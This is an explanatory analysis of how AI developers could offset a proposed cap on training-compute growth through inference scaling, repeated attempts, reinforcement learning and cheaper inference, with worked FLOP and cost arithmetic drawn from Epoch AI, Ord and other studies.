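# How AI developers could keep capabilities rising under a cap on training-compute growth

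## What a cap on training-compute growth limits

A cap on training-compute growth is a proposed rule under which the largest permitted AI training run could grow by at most a fixed factor each year. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to make a model, and there is a good case for limiting it. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard kept by an independent nonprofit research institute, training with more compute, power and data has consistently led to better performance. Developers also know roughly how much compute a run will take before they start it, whereas nobody can predict the finished model's abilities nearly as well.

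Those abilities also depend on more than training compute. A developer that cannot make its training runs larger still has money, chips, data and staff, and will look for other uses for them. How much the cap slows AI progress depends on how much capability those other uses add.

### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers called parameters. It reads and writes text in tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. In pretraining, the first and usually broadest stage of training, the model goes through trillions of tokens and predicts each one from those before it. The loss measures the error in these predictions. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so it is near zero when that probability is near one. After each batch of text, the training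 algorithm shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss.

The loss falls along a smooth curve as parameters and training text increase. Researchers call the equations for such curves scaling laws, and developers use them to forecast the loss of a large training run from a series of small ones. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the previous one did.

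Post-training covers all later training of the same model. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. Inference is running the trained model, for customers or inside the company, without changing its parameters.

The unit for all this work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Conventions differ slightly. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which draws on Epoch AI's records, counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP, and takes training compute to be pretraining plus fine-tuning. Two rules of thumb then cover most cases. To process one token, a model with N parameters uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N FLOP. Training adds a second pass, backwards through the network, to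 work out how each parameter should change. That pass costs about twice as much as the first, or 4N. For D training tokens:

- training compute ≈ 6ND FLOP
- inference compute ≈ 2N FLOP per token

Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, which gives a total of 3.8×10^25 FLOP, the same figure as in Epoch AI's list of the largest models. Running the model takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, or about 8×10^11 FLOP per token. Inference has therefore used more compute than training once the model has processed about 47 trillion tokens, three times the number it was trained on.

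Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but activates 37 billion per token. For these models, N in both rules is the number of active parameters. The rules also leave out the extra computation that very long inputs require, so they are accurate only to about an order of magnitude.

### The cap and the trend

If C_0 is the largest run allowed at the start and g the yearly growth factor, the largest run allowed after t years is

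C_max(t) = C_0 × g^t

One proposal, modeled on the 2°C climate target, would limit growth in training compute to 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year until 2050. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the annual growth factor g is 10^0.2, or about 1.58, and the largest permitted training run doubles roughly every 18 months. The proposal was meant as a target that governments and companies could converge on, and it left open exactly how to measure the growth.

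Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval: four to six times), according to Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026. That is 0.7 OOM a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. At the cap's 0.2 OOM a year, each year of growth at the old rate would take three and a half years.

Training-compute growth might have slowed even without a cap. Developers achieved fivefold annual growth by using more chips, better chips and longer training runs. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier models had grown about 1.4-fold a year, but that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, a limit it expected developers to reach around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else made up the difference, fivefold growth would fall to about 3.6-fold. Developers could compensate with still more chips, so the trend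 line is not necessarily wrong, but it may be a high estimate of what a cap would prevent.

The cap's starting level, C_0, matters as much as its growth rate, g. The 0.2 OOM proposal set the cap at 10^24 FLOP in 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1×10^25 FLOP, was already over the cap when it came out in 2023, and the cap would not reach that level until 2029. The proposal would therefore have halted record training runs for the rest of the decade, then allowed slow growth. Critics pointed out that every developer without a model of GPT-4's size would have had to agree to stay behind those that had one. A cap that starts from the current record avoids that objection, but it doesn't pause record runs.

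A fixed ceiling is the case where g equals 1 in the formula, but it works differently from a growth cap. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* presents a draft treaty of this type, whose main provision bans developing AI systems above a set amount of compute. Under a fixed ceiling, every further gain at the frontier has to come from something other than larger runs. A growth cap allows some of the gain from scale each year, and eventually all of it. At 0.2 OOM a year, the permitted run takes ten and a half years to reach the size that the old trend would have reached in three. Legal thresholds such as the European Union's 10^25 FLOP differ from both, since they attach duties to large models without forbidding them.

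Any cap with a small g also requires accurate counts of training compute, and outside estimates are too imprecise. Even when Epoch is confident of a figure, its 90% range extends a factor of three either way, and for speculative figures the factor is 31. If a cap allows growth of 1.58 times a year, a factor of three equals about 2.4 years of permitted growth. A regulator would therefore have to work from developers' own records.

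### A developer three years into the cap

The largest training run recorded in Epoch AI's summary of its findings, which dates from about mid-2026, is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5×10^26 FLOP, took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 (the field's usual standard for comparison) and cost $490 million. It warns that these figures rest largely on vague public statements from xAI.

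The real record is probably higher by now. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026, found no reliable compute estimates for recent models, but it quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* reached a similar number by calculating that 200,000 H100s, running for three months at 40% of their peak 8-bit rate, perform about 1.3×10^27 FLOP. These are outside guesses, and 5×10^26 remains the better-documented starting point. Doubling it would double every run size in the table below without changing the ratios between them.

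Suppose a cap lets training compute grow by a factor of 1.58 a year from 5×10^26 FLOP, while the computing power of a developer's fleet of chips triples each year. Tripling is close to the industry's recent pace. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's total has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022.

| Years under the cap | Largest permitted run (FLOP) | Largest run on the old trend (FLOP) | Size of the fleet | Share of the fleet a permitted run takes (start = 1) |
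|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5×10^26 | 5×10^26 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 8×10^26 | 2.5×10^27 | 3 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 1.3×10^27 | 1.3×10^28 | 9 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 2×10^27 | 6×10^28 | 27 | 0.15 |

After three years, the largest run the cap permits is about 31 times smaller than it would have been on trend. The run has grown fourfold but the fleet has grown 27-fold, so the run's share of the fleet's yearly output is about a seventh of what it was. If the record run used a fifth of that output in the first year, the record run three years later would use 3%.

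A permitted run would be small relative to existing hardware. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At the efficiency of Grok 4's original training run, it could repeat that run in about a week and complete the year-three run in about four weeks.

The table also shows that the old trend could not have continued much longer without faster chip purchases. With runs growing fivefold a year and fleets threefold, the largest run takes a larger share of the fleet each year, and a run that began at a fifth of the fleet would need 93% of it by year three. This is a second reason to think that the 31-fold gap overstates the cap's effect.

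### Where the money goes instead

A developer with a budget spends on each input until the last dollar buys about as much capability there as it would anywhere else. When a rule limits one input, the developer shifts the money it would have spent there to whichever unrestricted input now gives the largest gain. Economists call this substitution. As spending on that input rises, its return falls, and the developer starts spending more on other inputs too.

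According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the performance of AI chips per dollar improves by 49% a year, so under a growth cap of 1.58 times a year, the cost of the largest permitted run rises by only about 6% a year. On the old trend, training costs have grown 3.5 times a year. Starting from Grok 4's $490 million, the largest permitted run in year three would cost about $590 million, compared with about $21 billion on the old trend. A developer able to raise the larger sum would have about $20 billion left to spend on something else.

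A mild cap therefore reduces a developer's capabilities very little. If the cap is just below the size of run the developer would have chosen, a dollar moved from training to another input adds almost as much capability as it would have in training. The losses mount as the gap widens, because further spending on the other inputs adds less, while the forgone training would have added more. A growth cap set below the trend starts out mild and tightens each year, by a factor of about three in the example. How quickly it slows progress depends on whether the other inputs can replace training or only work well alongside it. If extra inference compute helps a weak model little and a strong one a great deal, limiting training will eventually limit the gains from inference too.

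In 2025, even without a cap, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes this to OpenAI's shift towards post-training. Scaling up post-training on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and compute, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. This comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch thinks GPT-5 likely took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, because OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A cap on the size of the largest run would not limit spending on experiments, provided that each experiment stayed under the cap.

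The episode is evidence that developers readily switch methods when the returns favour it. It is weaker evidence about a lasting cap, because OpenAI was free to return to larger runs, and Epoch expected it to do so once it had learned to scale post-training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) examines a more lasting form of the same pressure, created by the "pretraining frontier", the limit that scarce resources place on the capabilities a developer can reach by scaling pretraining alone. The paper argues that rules based on the scale of pretraining become vulnerable as developers push past this frontier by other means, and recommends that governments also monitor data, inference compute and algorithmic innovation.

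### Three questions about any substitute

People who argue about substitutes for training compute often run three questions together:

- Does the technique save training FLOP, so that a smaller run reaches the same capability?
- Does it raise capability when training FLOP stay the same?
- Does the rule count the operations that the technique uses?

A cap on training-compute growth limits some ways of raising capability more than others. A better training algorithm saves FLOP, and a developer already at the cap can use all the FLOP saved to make a more capable model. Letting a finished model work on a problem for longer can improve its answers without adding training FLOP, so a rule written in training FLOP does not limit it. Reinforcement learning usually raises capability by adding training FLOP, so how much it helps under a cap depends on whether the rule counts post-training, and whether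 it counts the attempts that the model generates during that training.

Training a small model on an unusually large amount of text, known as overtraining, takes more FLOP to reach a given loss than training a larger model would. Developers do it because, by the 2N rule, a smaller model uses less compute per token, so the same inference budget produces more tokens. Distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model, reduces the compute needed to train the student, but somebody has to train the teacher first. Whether distillation saves any compute under the cap depends on how large the teacher was and whether the cap counts the teacher's training compute toward the student's total.

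To make up fully for the cap in the example, substitutes would have to be worth multiplying training compute by about 3.2, or half an order of magnitude, every year. Only progress beyond what would have happened without the cap counts towards that factor. Developers were already improving their algorithms and lengthening their models' reasoning while training compute grew fivefold, and they would have continued without a cap. Such improvements still raise capability under the cap, but they narrow the gap between the capped and uncapped worlds only to the extent that the diverted money and chips bring them sooner or carry them further.

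## Spending more compute when the model runs

A developer whose training run has reached the cap can still let the finished model work longer on each problem, which researchers call inference scaling. How much the extra compute helps depends mainly on how easy the answers are to check and how good the model was to begin with.

### Forms of inference scaling

The simplest way to spend more compute when a model runs is to have it reason for longer. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation per token, so it can do very little if it must answer at once. If it writes out intermediate steps first, every later token can build on them, and the model can break up the problem, notice a mistake and go back. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was the first model trained to reason this way at length. OpenAI published a chart with it showing that accuracy on AIME, a mathematics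 competition for American high-school students, rose from about 20% to about 80% with 100 times more inference compute. On those figures, each tenfold increase in compute added about 30 percentage points. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) cautions against reading much into the chart, which has few data points and no numbers on its compute axis.

A developer can also run the model many times on the same problem and keep the best answer. This requires a way to pick that answer, such as a program that tests code, a proof checker, a vote among the attempts, or another model acting as judge.

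Search applies the same idea to unfinished answers. At each step, the system generates several possible continuations, estimates how promising each one is, and spends most of its compute on the best branches. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reports that the final network of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search, which is professional level. With search, which calls the network thousands of times, the same network was rated 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. But Go has fixed rules and an unambiguous winner, so the program could look ahead reliably, and few useful tasks are like that.

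An agent is a model that runs in a loop, taking an action, reading the result and deciding what to do next. One task may need hundreds of calls to the model, and a team of agents can divide a large task among themselves. Small error rates add up over long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and any failure ruins the whole, an agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time finishes correctly only 37% of the time, while one that succeeds 99.9% of the time finishes correctly 90% of the time. Agents can improve these odds by finding and repairing their own errors. Still, a slightly better model can be far better at long tasks, so more running time may be a poor replacement for more training on them.

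### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, ten attempts give a 10% chance of at least one success, 100 give 63% and 300 give 95%. When the success rate is small, the number of attempts needed is roughly inversely proportional to it, so a model with a tenth of the success rate needs about ten times as many attempts. If this relationship always held, a developer could make up for almost any shortfall in training by paying for more attempts.

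Under the formula, a problem counts as solved if any attempt is correct, but someone still has to identify the correct answer. Suppose 10,000 attempts at p = 1% produce 100 correct answers and 9,900 wrong ones. A checker that accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones will approve 100 correct answers and 99 wrong ones. About half of the approved answers are wrong, and more attempts won't change that proportion. The check has to be cheap as well as reliable. If an expert needs an hour to judge each answer, the experts will soon cost more than the compute.

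*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar result in a mathematical model simple enough to solve exactly. In that model, drawing more candidate answers helps more than adding training data if the system that scores the candidates is good and the task is easy enough. The advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

Real attempts are also not independent, because they all come from the same parameters and so share the same gaps in knowledge and tend to make the same mistakes. Each failure is evidence that the model cannot solve the problem, which lowers the odds for the next attempt. Suppose two models each solve 1% of a benchmark's problems on the first try. One has a 1% chance on every problem, so after 100 attempts at each it has solved about 63% of them. The other always solves the same 1% of problems and never solves the rest, so it stays at 1% however many attempts it makes.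 Actual models fall somewhere between these two, and a first-try score isn't enough to tell where.

*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), a study of a solvable linear model, finds that how quickly extra attempts reduce failures depends on how much training the model has had. While further training still improves that speed, the best split of a fixed compute budget puts more into training than it would if this effect were ignored. A developer limited by the cap can't add that training compute, but it can change the model's size and the amount of training data. A smaller model can make more attempts on the same inference budget, and *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that a developer who knows the inference budget in advance should take it into account when choosing both.

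### The exchange rate between training and inference

In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated how much training compute a developer could save with each of several techniques that use more compute at inference. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their results, three of which concern the methods described above.

| Technique | Most training compute saved | Extra inference compute over the same range |
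|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts, cheap check | 3 OOM (1,000-fold) | 6 OOM (1,000,000-fold) |
| Repeated attempts, expensive check | 1 OOM (10-fold) | 1.45 OOM (28-fold) |
| Tree search in games | 1.6 OOM (40-fold) | 1.6 OOM (40-fold) |

As a rule of thumb, they expected each technique to save about one order of magnitude of training compute in exchange for somewhat more than one order of magnitude of extra inference compute. They thought that combining techniques could save only two or three orders of magnitude, because methods that work in similar ways interfere with each other. The much wider range in the first row applies to tasks such as writing a program that passes automatic tests or finding a formal proof, and they doubted that many economically important tasks were like this.

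These estimates predate reasoning models, but they are enough to illustrate how much extra compute a cap would require. Suppose a tenfold cut in training compute can be offset by exactly a tenfold increase in inference compute, and a developer can get the same performance either from 10 units of each or from 1 unit of training and 100 of inference. The first option uses 20 units in total and the second uses 101. Epoch AI used this comparison to argue that developers who are free to choose will spend similar amounts of compute on training and inference. A cap forces them towards the second option. In year three of the earlier example, when the permitted training run is 31 times smaller than on trend, matching the uncapped model for every user would take 31 times more inference compute, and total compute would be about 16 times what the uncapped developer needs. This assumes that the same trade-off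 holds that far from an even split.

More recent experiments give a similar rate over a short range. In *FLOP-Efficient Training* (2026), researchers at Huawei and the University of Waterloo stopped training early and let the unfinished model use more compute per question. In the best case, they cut training FLOP by 92%, a factor of about 12, without losing accuracy. The trade is favourable here because late training improves a model little per FLOP.

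The widest comparison, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), uses public benchmark results to test whether inference scaling defeats a proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It matches scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. It then groups the benchmark runs into bands by training compute and by tokens used, and averages the ten best scores in each combination. The main benchmarks were graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), AIME problems, the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and a test of reasoning over long documents.

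At any given number of tokens, models with more training compute scored higher. Combinations of training compute and tokens that produced equal scores formed rough L shapes. In the bend of the L, a developer can use less training compute and make up for it with more tokens. Along each arm, adding more of one no longer reduces how much of the other is needed. In every half-year of releases that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores also stopped rising beyond some number of tokens. That number has generally grown, so newer models can benefit from more inference before their scores level off.

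Ruiloba Portilla's headline figure is that saving one order of magnitude (OOM) of training compute requires about 1.4 OOM more inference. It comes from a single comparison: to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with around 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with around 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. But those token counts differ by a factor of 14.4, which is 1.16 OOM. The discrepancy grows with the gap in training compute. If the rate held across the 31-fold gap in year three, closing it would take about 54 times as many tokens at 1.16 and about 120 times as many at 1.4.

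Counting tokens also overstates the extra inference compute the substitution requires, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. When developers divide training compute evenly between a larger model and more data, the number of parameters grows with the square root of the compute. A model with a tenth of the training compute then has about a third of the parameters, so 14.4 times the tokens take only 4.5 times the FLOP, or 0.66 OOM. Actual models do not always follow that rule. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as its gpt-oss-20b, but it activates only 1.4 times as many parameters per token (5.1 billion against 3.6 billion). At that ratio, 14.4 times the tokens would take about 1 OOM more inference compute. So on this one benchmark, the substitution probably takes less compute than the token count suggests.

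An error in the other direction is harder to estimate. The models in the two groups differ in age, training data and methods as well as compute. If the smaller models that reach 70% also had better post-training, some of the apparent gain from extra tokens comes from that training. The training-compute figures for most closed models are also outside estimates, and each band is half an order of magnitude wide.

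The two gpt-oss models make a cleaner comparison, because OpenAI released them on the same day. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as many points as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests the use of software tools in conversation, the smaller model gained more, perhaps because the problems were already easy enough for it. In general, the larger model gained more from extra tokens on the harder benchmarks. Ruiloba Portilla at one point concludes the opposite, that inference substitutes for training most effectively on hard, long tasks. But if the smaller model gains little from extra tokens on hard problems, inference is a weak substitute for training on those problems.

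Part of the range that Villalobos and Atkinson found is no longer available either. According to Ruiloba Portilla, a model without reasoning would need ten times the training compute to match a reasoning model of similar scale on several science and mathematics benchmarks. Developers already sell reasoning models routinely, so they can't get that gain again when a cap arrives.

### Ord's argument about training thresholds

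Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, has made the best-known case that inference scaling undermines rules based on training compute. He set it out first in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), with a rule of thumb for combining the two kinds of compute:

effective OOM = OOM of pretraining + 0.7 × OOM of inference

A model trained on 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times the usual inference compute has an effective size of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, close to the 27 of a model trained on 10^27 FLOP. The smaller model would be below every threshold then in force but perform like one far above them.

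Ruiloba Portilla regards the benchmark data as weakening this argument, but the data and the argument give the same rate, since Ord's 0.7 is 1 divided by 1.4. They differ in how far the trade extends. In Ord's example, inference replaces three orders of magnitude of training compute, while the GPQA comparison covers only one. In the 2023 table, only repeated attempts with a check that takes little compute reach three orders of magnitude, and they require a million times more inference compute, compared with ten thousand times in Ord's example.

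Ord acknowledged the plateaus from the start but argued that developers were learning to get past them. His main evidence was o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, which was still improving on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles when it used 10,000 times as much compute as the small model o1-mini. However, that comparison covers several models, and the largest jump was from o1, whose versions scored between 25% and 32%, to o3, whose versions scored between 76% and 88%. OpenAI had changed the training between those two models as well as the amount of inference.

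The plateaus are fairly good evidence that thinking longer about exam questions stops helping, but much weaker evidence about agents or about problems whose answers can be checked mechanically. Ruiloba Portilla measured single runs of each benchmark, which leaves out repeated attempts with a filter, the method with the longest range in the 2023 table. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so some levelling off is inevitable on the easier tests. The runs with the highest token counts may also come from models that are merely verbose, in which case they are weak evidence of how the best model would perform with a larger budget.

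Ord first wrote that inference scaling would "derail" governance by training thresholds, but by October 2025 he had revised this to say that it could "potentially undermine" it. He now adds that thresholds need not be abandoned, since models with large training runs benefit from extra inference too. The same point applies to a growth cap. Every developer at the cap can add inference, and the largest permitted model will usually be the best one to add it to. This raises capabilities across the frontier, but the permitted level of training still limits the gain.

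A developer can apply 100,000 times as much inference compute to a few important tasks without doing so for all of its customers, and the plateaus weaken this part of the argument less than the rest. For Llama 3.1, an answer of 10,000 tokens takes about 8×10^15 FLOP. Multiplying that by 100,000 gives 8×10^20 FLOP, or about 1/50,000 of the model's training compute. A large developer has enough compute to do this thousands of times a year. It is harder to know whether the model could use the compute well, though mathematics provided some evidence during 2026.

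### Very large budgets in mathematics

Mathematics is close to the ideal case for inference scaling. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step, so the computer rejects false proofs no matter how many the model produces. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem they meant to solve.

In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, by proving that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran up to 10,000 agents, probably at a cost of millions of dollars. Groups of agents followed different lines of reasoning, and OpenAI's researchers carried useful ideas from one group to another. According to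 OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents found the answer about 88 hours after the first of them started, and the Lean version of the proof took another 17. If all 10,000 had run for the full 88 hours, they would have done about 100 years of work for a single agent.

The size of the budget may not fully explain the result. OpenAI launched the effort partly because of what it called a "step change" in the model's performance, and nobody has published what the previous model would have done with the same 10,000 agents.

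Other results of the same period were much cheaper. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. The tokens used to find all ten would have cost about $2,000 at the company's public prices. OpenAI posted results on 372 more problems in October. Most of them came from one prompt to one agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000, in *On mass-produced math*.

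Such averages leave out the failed attempts. Willison made this point about the August results, for which OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get its 372 October results. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each result cost about 11 times the quoted amount, or between $1,100 and $11,000, which is still cheap for an open problem. The results are also uneven. Leech and colleagues count complete Lean proofs for 42% of them, and OpenAI has withdrawn three. One of the most important, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, came from a different procedure that Leech and colleagues believe took far more than three hours of compute.

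Spending more on inference can also fail to produce a correct answer. The mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid told Scientific American that in a test of research mathematics earlier in the year, teams of overlapping models sometimes ran up almost $1,000 in charges and returned a wrong answer (*AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models in November 2026. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing power went into the proof.

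The cheap results may matter more than the expensive one for judging the effects of a cap. Anyone could buy a thousand dollars of inference in 2024, but that year's models could not solve these problems with it, so the improvement since then came mostly from better models. A developer limited to smaller training runs would have a weaker model unless better methods made up the difference, and it is unclear how many of the 372 problems that model could have solved with a larger inference budget. The Navier–Stokes effort suggests that large budgets help a model solve problems it is already close to solving. Gains from extra inference should be smaller in areas without a proof checker.

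### What inference costs, and how fast the cost falls

A developer spends training compute once, however often the model is used, but spends inference compute again on each task. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) measured both for systems that do a short extra round of training on each new ARC puzzle before answering. The original training took about 1,180 GPU-hours. The extra rounds accounted for about 76% of all the compute measured, and would have to be repeated for a new set of puzzles.

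The compute needed per task limits how widely a developer can use inference scaling. Ord observes that if a model needs 100 times more compute per task, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks. This also limits how many AI workers a fleet of chips could run. A developer under the cap could show remarkable results on selected problems long before it could offer the same performance to ordinary customers.

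The delay may be short. Epoch AI estimated in February 2026 that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it costs $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that. In one of Epoch AI's examples, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token from the newer model cost more, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, which is equivalent to fivefold a year.

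Other estimates are far higher. Ruiloba Portilla calculated the cost of running the whole Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a set of benchmarks, and tracked the cheapest model to reach each of several scores over time. The median decline in cost was 73-fold a year. An average weighted toward the better-fitting trends was 32,000-fold a year, but removing one score level cut it to 27-fold. The trend at the removed level began with o1, which was exceptionally expensive to run.

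Much of this spread comes from the starting point. The first model to reach a given score is often expensive, and a cheaper rival may follow within weeks. A threefold fall in price over eight months is a factor of 5 a year, but the same fall in one month, extended over twelve, is a factor of more than 500,000. Estimates based on the price per token also ignore how many tokens each model needs. Small, cheap models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real work. Partly for that reason, Epoch AI now considers its earlier study, which found a median decline of 50 times a year with a range from 9 to 900, poor evidence on this question. For difficult tasks, the 5 to 10 range is more believable, although Epoch AI offers it as a rough figure and expects that the decline could slow, since very small models may never become good general agents.

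Not all of the decline would be a gain from inference scaling. Better chips account for a factor of about 1.5 a year. The remaining factor of roughly 3.4 to 6.7 comes from faster software for running models, shorter reasoning, and small models that can do what only large ones could do before. Those small models are the result of better training, often with a larger model as the teacher. Counting them as both cheaper inference and progress in training methods would be double counting. A cap that held back the largest models could also slow this part of the decline.

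## Reinforcement learning after pretraining

A developer can spend compute on improving a finished model with reinforcement learning (RL) instead of on running it for longer, and every later user benefits. RL is hard to count under a cap on training FLOP because much of its computation produces the model's attempts at tasks, and only the rest adjusts parameters.

### One training step

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task by a model during RL. A common way to learn from rollouts is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which researchers at DeepSeek published in 2024. One step goes like this:

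1. The model writes a group of rollouts for the same problem, say 16.
2. A program scores each rollout, with 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The algorithm compares each score r with the group's average. The result is the rollout's advantage: (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. The algorithm updates the parameters, so that the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and those in rollouts with a negative advantage become less likely. It limits how far one update can move any token's probability.

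If 4 of the 16 rollouts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so training reinforces a rare success much more strongly. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Training problems have to be neither too easy nor too hard for the current model. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used 48 problems with 16 rollouts each for most updates. They left out groups of rollouts that all received the same score, and stopped using a problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time.

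### Counting the FLOP

For a model with N active parameters, generating a token takes about 2N FLOP and training on it takes about 6N. If the developer trains on every rollout, each token takes about 8N FLOP, a quarter of it for generation. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that RL for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 used about 6×10^23 FLOP and 2 trillion generated tokens. R1 has 37 billion active parameters, the same as DeepSeek-V3. At 8N FLOP per token, 2 trillion tokens would take 8 × 37 billion × 2 trillion = 5.9×10^23 FLOP, which agrees with Epoch's estimate.

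If the developer keeps only one rollout in ten, the model generates ten tokens for every token it trains on. Generation then takes 20N and the update 6N, so a rule that counts only parameter updates misses about 77% of the compute (20N of 26N). In general, if the developer keeps a fraction f of the rollouts, generation's share of the compute is 2 / (2 + 6f), which is 40% when it keeps half.

Scoring the rollouts can add more compute. Running a unit test takes little, but *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out that learned verifiers, models that grade the reasoning, add inference compute. If a judge as large as the trained model reads every rollout once, that adds another 20N in the one-in-ten case, and counting only the updates leaves out 87% of the total compute.

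RL's share of compute also depends on whether it is measured in FLOP or chip-hours. Khatri and colleagues used 64 of their 80 GPUs only to generate rollouts. A model writes one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory. If the run had trained on every rollout, the generating chips would have done a quarter of the FLOP on four-fifths of the hardware. DeepSeek reported 100,000 chip-hours of RL for R1-Zero, a sister model of R1, which is 3.75% of the pretraining figure. Epoch AI estimates R1's RL at about 20% of pretraining, which is probably too high unless R1 needed far more RL than R1-Zero.

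### The dispute over returns

The first increases in RL added little to total training compute because RL started so small. Until about September 2024, according to Epoch AI, developers typically used 100 times more compute on pretraining than on everything after it. If pretraining is 1 unit and RL is 0.01, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1. The next tenfold increase raises it to 2, and the one after that to 11. Under a cap on the total, the first increase would take up little of the allowed compute, but the third would require a much smaller pretraining run. If the cap covered only pretraining, a developer could make all three increases without shrinking that run.

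Ord argues that these increases improve performance only a little. His main evidence is a pair of OpenAI charts plotting o1's AIME score against RL compute and inference compute. Using 100 times more RL compute raises the score from about 33% to about 66%, while using 100 times more inference compute raises it from 20% to 80%. The RL line is roughly half as steep, so Ord infers that RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain, or 10,000 times more compute to match 100 times more inference. That figure assumes the slope is exactly half, whereas the percentages give about 4,300 times. Later OpenAI results for o3 and GPT-5 broadly fit his pattern.

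Epoch AI replies that there is too little data to support a figure like Ord's 10,000. It also expects that better algorithms have steepened the curve since o1. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, their improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, although at far smaller scales than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL while RL was a small share of total costs, and much of its later effort went into new subjects. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's 10,000 to about 100, the same as for inference, so the figure is too sensitive to the algorithm to be a good basis for policy.

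The two sides partly agree. Epoch AI accepts that when a model can solve a task at all, more inference often seems to improve performance more efficiently than more RL. It also accepts that RL enables models to solve new tasks largely by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, which increase inference costs.

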